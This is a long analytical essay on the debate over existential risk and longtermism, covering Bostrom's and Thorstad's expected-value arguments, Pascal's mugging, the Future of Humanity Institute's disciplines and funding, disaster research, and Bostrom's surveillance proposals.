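The most famous example is Bostrom's 2013 calculation of the value of reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰). He gives a 1% chance to an estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of future life, most of them lived by minds running on computers, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Multiplying those lives by 1% and by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom wrote that the reduction would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives. A reader who could not reproduce the sum asked about it in a post, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. An error by a factor of ten billion would be serious in most fields, but it does not change the conclusion here, because either figure is far larger than the good a charity could otherwise do today.

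Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* starts from Bostrom's more cautious calculation, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. A population of one billion on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁶ lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

The argument needs four premises:

1. There is at least a small chance, say 1%, that the future will be astronomically valuable if humanity survives the present dangers.
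2. Something people can do now would make survival at least slightly more likely.
3. No equally credible possibility makes the same action astronomically harmful.
4. People ought to choose the action with the highest expected value, even if nearly all of that value comes from unlikely outcomes.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the general principle in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). Suppose someone is 99% sure of a model on which a programme will save 100 lives, and gives 1% to a model on which it will save a billion. The expected value is about ten million lives, and becoming 99.5% sure of the first model would only halve it. Chappell complains that critics often calculate from the most likely model alone. His arithmetic is correct, and his argument extends Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about model error.

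Chappell makes an exception for cases where an equally large possibility points the other way, which is why the argument needs its third premise. He also accepts that his principle covers many causes besides existential risk. One is economic growth, which the economist Tyler Cowen defends as a way to benefit the far future. But faster growth might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Someone who gives each possibility a 1% chance has reasons with astronomical stakes both for and against faster growth, and has to compare the probabilities more precisely than "at least 1%" allows.

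### What one safer century is worth

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less valuable it is to make it safer. He is a consequentialist and does not reject the ethics behind the argument he criticizes.

Take Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), and suppose that every later century is equally dangerous. Let r be the risk per century and v the value of each century that humanity survives. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

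v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r = 1/6, this comes to 5v. Removing all of this century's risk would guarantee v and leave the same prospects afterwards, worth 5v, so the total would rise to 6v. The gain is v whatever the value of r. With r = 1/600, the total would rise from 599v to 600v.

An extra century for ten billion people is worth more than any health programme, but Bostrom calculated the value of a reduction in existential risk of only 10⁻²⁰. If v is ten billion lives, that reduction is worth less than a billionth of one life in this model, whereas his figures give 10³⁰ lives.

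In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, Thorstad compares humanity to a patient who can choose between a painful treatment with an even chance of success and a comfortable last couple of years. He would take the treatment at 34, because success would bring decades of life, but might not at 95, because something else would probably kill him soon.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects that people confuse the risk over one century with the risk over all of time. The seemingly tiny increase of a millionth of one percentage point in Bostrom's cautious calculation is an increase in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the average risk per century to be below about two in a million.

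Astronomical stakes therefore need a further claim, that the risk will soon fall steeply and stay low. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in a million in every century afterwards. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 167,000v. If people are unsure whether the risk will fall, and think that otherwise it will stay at one in six, the gain depends on how likely they think the fall is:

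| Probability that the risk will fall | Expected gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | v |
| One in a million | 1.2v |
| One in 10,000 | 18v |
| 1% | 1,700v |
| Certain | 167,000v |

The table supports one of Chappell's criticisms of Thorstad, that calling the hypothesis "probably false" is not enough to undermine the case for reducing existential risk. Even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true multiplies the gain by more than a thousand, though a one-in-a-million chance hardly matters. The risk also has to fall soon. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, removing this century's risk would be worth only about a thirtieth as much, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

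### Where the 1% comes from

When a critic says that a claim is implausible and that nobody has given good evidence for it, a defender may answer, without offering new evidence, that the claim must have at least a 1% chance of being true and that this is enough. In December 2025 Thorstad named this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit".

Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. In his example, a dictator named Carol will torture every living being for a very long time. Nobody should give this a 1% chance, and there are countless hypotheses like it. Most of them must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true together. He points out that the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims. It requires risk to be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years without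 exception. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

A reader of his post gave a good example of how guessed probabilities can go wrong. Gravity weakens with the square of distance. If 60% of a class of seven-year-olds guess that power correctly, 20% guess the 20th power and 20% guess the 200th, then weighting the answers by their popularity gives about the 45th power. The most extreme guess dominates the average, although nobody had a reason for it.

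Chappell replied that he had not been arguing for any particular probability. His point was that critics must show the hypothesis's probability to be negligible, not just low, since even an unlikely event such as a house fire can be worth insuring against. He also objected that Thorstad treats his own sense of what is plausible as the default that everyone else has to argue against. Both replies are fair, but neither supports the 1% figure.

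The post *The Discount Rate Is Not Zero* argues that the risk of catastrophe will never disappear. In a 2022 reply, Carl Shulman, who has long researched these questions, said he expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop germs. Local production would leave fewer supply chains to break, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI systems that share human goals would block those that don't, and could enforce treaties for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching a secure state of this kind above 50%.

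These reasons have no counterpart in the story of Carol. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction and so has a motive to work to prevent it, while nobody is working to put Carol in power. But Shulman's reasons are mostly predictions about technologies that don't exist, and several probably depend on success with AI. Thorstad adds that people who believe risk is high now usually blame technology, so they need to explain why more technology will reverse the trend. That could happen, as it did in industrial cities, which were once deadlier than the countryside and later became healthier thanks to sewers and vaccines. But that change required particular inventions and governments willing to pay for them, and nobody knows whether every future danger will have an equivalent remedy.

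*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either way about whether humans will last a billion years. But uncertainty does not so clearly support a figure like 5%, because people's estimates depend on how the question is put. Someone might readily give humanity a 10% chance of lasting a billion years, but call it absurd to be confident that the average risk per century will stay below two in a million. The 10% estimate more or less requires treating a risk that low as a serious possibility.

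A commenter on Chappell's essay raised a similar objection, then withdrew it after realising that the risk need not fall very fast. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the expected length of the future has no limit. Such a decline is not absurd, since surviving many centuries is evidence that each one is fairly safe. But the expected length grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk is one in two this century, one in three the next and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about 16 centuries out of the next billion years. Halving each of these risks raises the figure to about 7,000, and nobody has the evidence to choose between two such patterns.

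Thorstad also sees a pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in the dangers people worry about. Researchers have examined asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change and found little chance that they will cause human extinction. Concern has moved to AI and engineered pandemics, which are much harder to study. Pierson and Gibert asked him whether this is what one should expect, since the remaining danger must lie where nobody has ruled it out. Thorstad agreed that it would be if people already knew that the total risk was high. If a 50-sentence book is known to contain one false sentence, and the first 49 are true, the last must be false. But if nobody knows whether the book contains a mistake, 49 true sentences are a reason to trust the 50th.

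This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a high total risk and then looks for risks that would account for it. It is weaker as a reason to think that AI is safe. The 50 sentences have the same author, whereas asteroids and AI have little in common, so a low risk from one is little evidence about the risk from the other. AI has also become easier to understand, because researchers can now test capable systems instead of reasoning about imaginary ones.

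Even someone who uses the gambit successfully may have to accept a much lower value for preventing a catastrophe. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) allows a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together, these reduce the value by a factor of 100. Thorstad also doubts that people will fill all the space available to them, since rich countries now have too few children to keep their populations steady. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 1% chance that they will, which reduces the value by another factor of 100, but considers these reductions trivial compared with 10⁵² lives.

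Thorstad's strategy is to keep asking for such concessions until the defender's advantage is gone. Five reductions by a factor of 100 would eliminate an advantage of ten billion to one, but would only reduce an advantage of 10³⁰ to 10²⁰. The strategy therefore seriously threatens the cautious version of the argument. Against the version with 10⁵² lives, Thorstad also has to show that the starting figure deserves far less than a 1% chance. A commenter on the Bulldog's reply noted that people who began by warning about dangerous technology now have an argument that also depends on that technology removing nearly every other danger. A reader who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming has little reason to accept that it will.

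### What a figure like one in six is good for

Ord's estimate of one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent collapse or tyranny. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction. Even Gibert, who discusses the subject carefully, makes this mistake in her interview with Thorstad. Cremer and Kemp also say that Ord's figure for AI, the largest part of the total at one in ten, relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers that may be a poor guide to existential risk.

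Thorstad is reluctant to publish his own figure, although he has said that it would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. He told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast on such a hard subject is mostly noise and the shared biases of the forecaster's community, and that people would take his number more seriously than it deserved. He also distrusts averages of other people's forecasts. If nine people say one in a million and the tenth says 10%, the average is about 1%, so the most worried person effectively decides the result. This is a good objection to averages, but the 2022 forecasting tournament reported medians, which one extreme answer can't move in this way.

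Chappell thinks refusing to give a number amounts to giving zero. This is often true in practice. If an official divides a budget according to expected deaths, a danger with no estimate gets no money. But people who refuse to give a single figure can still give a range, or say that one danger is worse than another, and both can guide a decision. Chappell's stronger point is that we can know some positive figure is better than zero without knowing which figure is best.

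Whether a rough estimate helps depends on how someone uses it. Suppose Ord's one in six were the chance that everyone alive would die. The expected loss would be about 1.3 billion present lives. At one in 600, it would be about 13 million. A government that cares only about its living citizens would conclude from either figure that the danger deserves serious work, though it might spend very different amounts. The rough estimate is useful here, and people can see how much depends on it. In Bostrom's calculation, the stakes are so large that the choice between one in six and one in 600 would make little difference.

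### Muggers and fanatics

The fourth premise leads to strange results when the probabilities are tiny. In Bostrom's version of the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability the man gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to outweigh it, so someone who always maximises expected value would have to hand over the wallet.

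Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain benefit, it ranks some tiny chance of a large enough benefit higher. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson traces this ranking to three assumptions: everyone's welfare counts equally whenever they live, benefits to different people add up, and people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Under these assumptions, a small chance of improving the far future is better than a sure benefit now if the improvement would affect enough lives.

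Chappell would refuse the mugger by giving the mugger's promise a vanishingly small probability, and he considers the scenarios in the debate over humanity's future far more credible. This is reasonable, but he still has to meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, since he needs some reason to consider the time of perils hypothesis credible.

Bentham's Bulldog goes much further, arguing that even a one in a trillion chance of incomprehensibly many happy minds would dominate the calculation, and that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. A commenter called Arepo gave the best reply. If there is some chance of infinite value after an action, there is also some chance of it without the action. Both options then have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values gives no reason to choose one over the other.

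Most defenders answer that the risks are not tiny. Greaves and William MacAskill, the philosophers who made the best-known academic case for strong longtermism, point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt, although the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is only about one in a million. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-directed spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe caused by AI. If that estimate is right, spending to protect the future is not comparable to paying the mugger, because its chance of success is higher than the risk that leads people to wear seat belts.

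The answer works for that estimate but not for Bostrom's calculation. A reduction of 10⁻²⁰, with a 1% chance that the future is as large as he supposes, leaves a one in 10²² chance of making the hoped-for difference. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. Thorstad notes that Borel put the level near one in a million and that Bradley Monton more recently suggested 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The chance in Bostrom's case is well below both. Defenders who say that the probabilities are respectable should therefore stop relying on his calculation.

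The chance of a disaster is also different from the chance that an action will prevent it. AI could have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe while a grant had a one in a trillion chance of stopping one. The chance that a whole society's efforts will prevent a catastrophe may be large enough to matter, just as a seat-belt law can save many lives even though each belt rarely saves anyone. But Thorstad points out that the chance of success gets much smaller if the benefit also depends on a steep fall in later risk and on several disputed ideas in ethics. This matters less to people who want to prevent the catastrophe for the sake of those alive today, since their argument doesn't depend on later risk falling.

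### How low the bar should be

Price (2023) makes a more modest version of the argument from stakes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's research on existential risk, was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He says responsible regulators need to consider both.

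His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company Thiokol warned that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected angrily, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the seals failed. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. Neither figure came from a large set of past launches, but the engineers' rough estimate would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to fly.

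Price compares this to the criminal courts, which place the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. With existential risk, wrongly dismissing a real danger is the more serious mistake, so he puts the burden on those who dismiss it. He answers the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that the expertise of the people giving the warning matters, and that leading AI scientists are not claiming tiny probabilities.

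This is a strong reason to listen to warnings, and *Nature*'s editors would have needed much better evidence than they gave to justify dismissing them. But taking a danger seriously can require less evidence than adopting a particular response to it. The Thiokol engineers wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, which would have been a small sacrifice compared with seven lives. The surveillance that Bostrom discusses in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" would be a far larger sacrifice, and an oppressive government might use it to stay in power for centuries. By Price's principle, people should take that danger seriously too, even if they think it unlikely.

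## The disciplines of the researchers

Price gives a warning more weight when experts make it, so it matters what macrostrategists are experts in. Critics complain that most of them were philosophers who had little contact with specialists in disasters, history or politics. The complaint combines three claims: that the researchers came from few disciplines, that they ignored disciplines relevant to their questions, and that they made mistakes as a result. Only the last would count against their conclusions, because the range of disciplines in a group doesn't settle whether it is right.

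### Who worked at the institute

Sandberg describes the Future of Humanity Institute as a multidisciplinary research group, and its best-known staff came from several disciplines. Bostrom had studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, Toby Ord was a computer scientist before he became a philosopher, and Eric Drexler was an engineer. Ough adds that the institute came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. It gave doctoral scholarships to Oxford students in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded its AI governance team, which became its largest.

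The first complaint is therefore false as a claim about the whole staff. Cremer and Kemp's narrower claim, that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field "at the highest levels", is easier to defend. Bostrom directed the institute throughout, and he and Ord wrote the books that outsiders are most likely to have read. Sandberg also admits that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, which he blames on the university's rules. Junior researchers usually had contracts of two or three years, and the institute offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. A zoologist on such a contract had much less influence on the institute's agenda than its director.

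Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work where there was no clear method yet. He often found this in people who knew several fields. That is a sensible approach for an institute with four researchers and an enormous subject. But someone who has read widely about disasters may not know which plausible assumptions have repeatedly failed in practice, while someone who has studied disasters for twenty years probably would.

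People from different disciplines can also think alike. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Shared assumptions make a group less reliable because its members are more likely to make the same mistakes. If nine people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 73% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 60% of the time.

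Cremer and Kemp argue that diversity matters more than individual ability. They cite a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones. But everyone in that model can tell which of two solutions is better, which macrostrategists usually can't do because nobody knows the right answers to their questions. A wider range of researchers would probably suggest more ideas and notice more bad assumptions, but the model doesn't show that they would choose the right ideas.

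### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

The strongest example of a neglected discipline is disaster research. Disaster researchers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, treat a hazard as only one of four components of risk, along with exposure, vulnerability and response. A river in flood is a hazard. The houses on its flood plain are exposed to it, and the people in them are more vulnerable if they sleep in basements and nobody warns them. The response can create risks of its own, for example if a new flood wall leads more families to build behind it. The same flood might kill nobody or thousands of people, depending on the other three components.

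According to Cremer and Kemp, most writing on existential risk concentrates on a few hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war and asteroids. For example, Ord considers supervolcanoes a possible existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp point out that smaller eruptions could also be catastrophic if they damaged infrastructure that much of the world depends on. In 2010, a fairly modest eruption in Iceland closed most of Europe's airspace for several days, although it threatened no one in Paris or Berlin.

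Their other example is a form of solar geoengineering in which aircraft or balloons would release fine particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This doesn't look like a global catastrophe by itself, but if a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the releases for a long time, the warming they had held back would arrive very quickly, and the survivors would face a second disaster. An analyst who assessed nuclear war and geoengineering separately could miss this. The danger also grows the longer a scheme has to run. If the chance of a long interruption were one in 500 each year, the chance of at least one over a century would be about 18%.

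These examples show a real gap, but they don't refute Ord's estimates. He estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, and a disaster that breaks supply chains and kills millions of people could fall far short of that. He also has a category for "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. Cremer and Kemp object that he gives risk factors a lower priority than direct risks, and that nobody understands societies well enough to separate the two so neatly.

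This objection matters most when people choose what to work on. Some writers have added up the harms of climate change, asked whether together they could kill everyone, and concluded that climate change is not an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp reply that they should have asked how much it raises the overall chance of extinction. If climate change had a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity directly, but also raised the chance of a nuclear war that did so from 1% to 1.2%, its indirect effect would be twenty times its direct one. A list of hazards that put 1.2% beside nuclear war could still give the right total, but a donor who used it to set priorities would wrongly put climate change near the bottom. Helping donors set priorities is a large part of what macrostrategists try to do, so this would be a serious mistake if the real numbers were anything like these.

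Cremer and Kemp mention a more specific problem in a footnote. The institute's upper bound on natural extinction, one in 14,000 a year, is based on how long humans have survived, so it assumes that people are as vulnerable now as in the Old Stone Age. Hunter-gatherers didn't depend on electricity or on grain from another continent, although there were far fewer of them and they had no telescopes to warn them of asteroids. The assumption is therefore doubtful, and a disaster researcher would probably have questioned it. But correcting it may not change much. Ord's best guess for natural risk is at most 0.05% per century. If people today were ten times as vulnerable as their ancestors, it would be 0.5%, still far below his one in six for all existential risks. His conclusion that the main dangers are human-made would still hold unless his estimates for those dangers are much too high.

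The institute also did some work on vulnerability and response. Sandberg lists a 2020 paper that he wrote with two colleagues on "defence in depth", which covers preventing disasters, responding to them and making humanity more resilient. He also joined the board of ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on feeding people after a global disaster. The reinsurance company Amlin paid the institute to study systemic risk, in particular whether insurers could all get into trouble together because they relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. By 2015 the researchers had produced a scoring system for this danger, and they later handed the work to another group at Oxford because it was "not a natural fit". They knew about systemic risk but thought other subjects deserved more of their time.

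Some researchers had also tried to bring the disaster framework into the field. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that divides global catastrophic risks into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. By May 2021 it had 24 citations, while Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers on existential risk had 1,046 between them. Bostrom's papers had been available for much longer, and they received about five times as many citations per paper per year. That is still a large gap, but a famous author's papers would probably have an advantage in any field.

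Cremer wants researchers to look further back, at the institutions and incentives that produce dangers. Ough's example is factory farms, which make it easier for diseases to pass from animals to people. A few companies profit from the farms while everyone shares the risk of a pandemic. People worried about existential risk have mostly promoted remedies such as better protective equipment. According to Ough, the institute usually replied that looking for deeper causes is legitimate but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small group. That is a fair argument for working on equipment, which one company can design and sell. But the institute was supposed to take the long view, so a lack of quick results was an odd reason for it to neglect a subject.

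### Extinction and genocide in the humanities

*Calamity Theory* makes a similar complaint on behalf of the humanities. Its main target is Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risk, which classifies genocide as a "local terminal risk", fatal to one people but not to humanity. Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The book criticizes this as callous and objects that no event in recorded history could count as existential by his standard. It also draws on Hannah Arendt's argument that totalitarian movements try to transform human nature. If so, the book argues, genocide does threaten a permanent loss of human potential, which is part of Bostrom's own definition of existential risk.

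The destruction of one people, however terrible, meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ruins the prospects of humanity as a whole, so Arendt's argument does not show that he put genocide in the wrong category. A regime that ruled the whole world forever and kept remaking people by such means would meet the definition. The dispute is mainly about what the word "existential" should cover, and resolving it would not change any estimate of how likely extinction is.

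To support the charge that scholars neglect human extinction, Bostrom observed in 2013 that a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Calamity Theory* repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. In JSTOR, which has more work from the humanities, it found 43,926 results for "genocide" and 66,809 for "human extinction". JSTOR searches the full text of articles, so many of those results may only mention the subject in passing. Bostrom was right that few papers addressed human extinction by name, but wrong if he meant that scholars had written little that could help someone think about it.

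The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte says that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the loss of cultures. Bostrom counted a catastrophe as "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it. Whether people recover, and what they lose for good, is partly an empirical question, and he could have learned from historians who have studied societies that lost most of their members within a few generations. Other societies existed alongside these, so their histories are an imperfect guide to a global collapse, but they are better evidence than an imagined case.

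Bostrom used a much cruder measure in his 2013 paper. Under a graph of world population, he noted that the 1918 influenza pandemic, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Such a graph shows only the total population, not whether a people, a language or a system of law disappeared. The critics have therefore found a gap in Bostrom's evidence, but they haven't shown whether historical research would raise or lower his estimates. Historians might find, for example, that survivors rebuild faster than he assumed.

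### Funders, journals and a disputed paper

Researchers are more likely to notice gaps like these if outsiders regularly check their work. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this happens enough, because most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and depends on a few very rich donors. The institute's funding became more concentrated over time. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016, about 60% of it came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

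Sandberg recalls that in the earlier years researchers sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills, and felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Their publications between November 2005 and July 2007 included 40 journal papers. Later funding let them choose their own questions. It also reduced their need to persuade people who didn't already share their view of what was important.

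Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". When the staff brainstormed about threats to the institute's survival in 2019, someone suggested that too much of its research might end up in private Google documents and never reach anyone else. Ten colleagues voted for this suggestion, and the most popular one received fifteen votes.

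Insiders disagree about what this did to the quality of the work. Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of it was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on global catastrophes, defended it, saying that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with significant research, unlike celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who had written about humanity's destiny without becoming experts on it. However, being more careful than Hawking on this subject is a modest achievement, and Baum had also written a paper with some of the institute's researchers.

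The most public dispute was about "Democratising Risk". Cremer and Kemp had more than twenty people review the paper, choosing about half of them because they expected scepticism, and released its 28th version. In a post on the EA Forum, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. She said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend the field's main funders. Others thanked the two privately but asked them to keep their agreement secret.

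Several funders replied to the post. Will MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned of angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Cremer had already said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. One critic of the paper thought the hostility was due more to its arguments than to its conclusions. The critic complained that the paper tried to cover too much and often supported a claim with only a citation or two. The critic also asked what people had done to try to prevent publication, which the post does not explain.

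There is no evidence here that any funder punished anyone. But people who are afraid will keep quiet whether or not their fear is justified, and their silence makes agreement within the field look stronger than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers accept a claim and 40 doubt it. If half of the doubters say nothing, an outsider will hear 60 in favour and 20 against, and may conclude that three-quarters of the experts agree. Macrostrategists and their critics both cite expert opinion where other evidence is thin, so this distortion could affect their conclusions.

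Commenters also argued about what funders owe their critics. One said that funders should stop supporting people who consistently make bad arguments, particularly if those arguments could do harm. Another replied that research money should not depend on agreeing with whoever provides it. Most people would accept both principles, but they are hard to apply together when a funder who holds the orthodox view has to decide whether a criticism of that view is a bad argument. A critic who is turned down has few other funders to turn to.

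Academic journals could provide an outside check, but Thorstad says that leading journals usually reject his criticisms of effective altruism because editors or referees think the positions he criticises are too weak to be worth discussing. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on mathematical arguments for power-seeking AI. The editor described the arguments as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to "speculative metaphysics", and worried that even a takedown might make them look respectable. On another occasion, a referee complained that Thorstad was too mild in writing that the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical" under many assumptions.

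Thorstad's experience is a small sample, and authors don't always know why a journal rejected them. If it is typical, macrostrategists can't treat the lack of published refutations as a sign that their arguments have survived scrutiny, since journals may have rejected the refutations. Nor have editors refuted a whole field by dismissing it in a paragraph. Thorstad adds that Open Philanthropy used to pay academics to review some of its reports but did not always act on the unfavourable reviews. Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report worked better in one respect, because readers could see the objections and Carlsmith's answers together and judge for themselves.

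### Questions without a department

Defenders can reply that people from other disciplines had to start the field. No university had a department devoted to human extinction from which Bostrom could have recruited. Sandberg notes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear place within a discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. When the institute turned to AI safety, some AI practitioners doubted that the subject was real science, and the institute's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them. Sandberg says that the institute's usual approach was to take up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and leave it to others once it was established.

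This is a good reply for AI in 2011, when few specialists were working on the dangers of systems that did not exist yet. It is less convincing for disasters and genocide, which communities of scholars were already studying. Researchers could have asked one of those scholars to read a draft without first inventing a discipline.

Defenders can also point out that an argument doesn't become false because a philosopher thought of it or a billionaire paid for it. A reader who can check every step doesn't need to know who wrote it. But many steps in macrostrategy are judgements about how likely something is, such as whether people would rebuild after a collapse or a government would heed a warning. Readers often have to take these on trust, and then it is reasonable to ask whether the author has any relevant experience.

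The field has also become broader. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator from the Oxford institute, as its founding executive director. Shahar Avin, a researcher there, helped devise a classification of global catastrophes that Cremer and Kemp cite as one of the few alternatives to a list of hazards. It sorts catastrophes by which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread and why people would fail to prevent it. In 2024 SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, also from the centre, edited *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a large collection of the field's papers. Critics who treat Bostrom's essays as the whole field are therefore increasingly out of date, although his definition of existential risk remains influential.

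Recruiters in 2026 still look for much the same qualities as Bostrom did. 80,000 Hours tells would-be macrostrategists that creativity, unusual analytical intelligence and a willingness to work on ill-defined questions matter far more than any particular degree. It lists history, politics, international relations, philosophy, economics, physics, mathematics and AI as useful backgrounds. It also warns that people who want to do this work at a university may struggle to find a supervisor for such unusual ideas, and that a doctorate in philosophy may be the easiest route. As long as other departments are reluctant to supervise such projects, a historian or disaster researcher will have a harder time pursuing them than a philosopher, regardless of what employers say they prefer.

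## Recommendations without institutions to carry them out

More historians and political scientists in the field might have asked early on who was supposed to carry out its advice. Macrostrategists often address "humanity" or "civilisation", neither of which has a budget, a parliament or a police force. Critics object that such advice doesn't specify an actor, legal power, incentive or safeguard, so nobody can judge whether it is feasible or safe. For example, a network of cameras might prevent a massacre or keep a dictator in power, depending on the government, so readers can't tell which to expect from the cameras' capabilities alone.

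A recommendation can lack an institution to carry it out even if its goal is right. Most people would agree that the world would be safer without nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't help India and Pakistan give up their weapons at the same time.

### Four questions

Anyone assessing a recommendation can ask:

1. Who would act?
2. What authority would they have?
3. Why would they do it?
4. What would happen if they abused their power?

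The smallpox campaign had fairly good answers. The World Health Organization coordinated it from 1967, and national health ministries carried out the vaccinations under powers they already had. Rich countries had a reason to help pay, because eradication would let them stop vaccinating their own people. Protection against abuse was weaker, and in parts of South Asia some vaccinators forced their way into homes and held people down. The campaign still succeeded, so a proposal can be worth supporting without perfect answers. A paper can also leave some answers to others, if it is clear about which are missing.

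### Surveillance and world government

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers how to protect a civilisation that might one day invent a technology that by default destroys it. He thinks stopping all research is unrealistic and changing people's motives wouldn't help much. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because a single attacker might be enough. His remaining general remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to control states.

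Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways people could use such a system.

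Nick Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been nearly $1.1 trillion a year. That was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, but less than 1% after adjusting for price differences between countries. Governments were already spending more than that on their armed forces, so money need not be the main obstacle.

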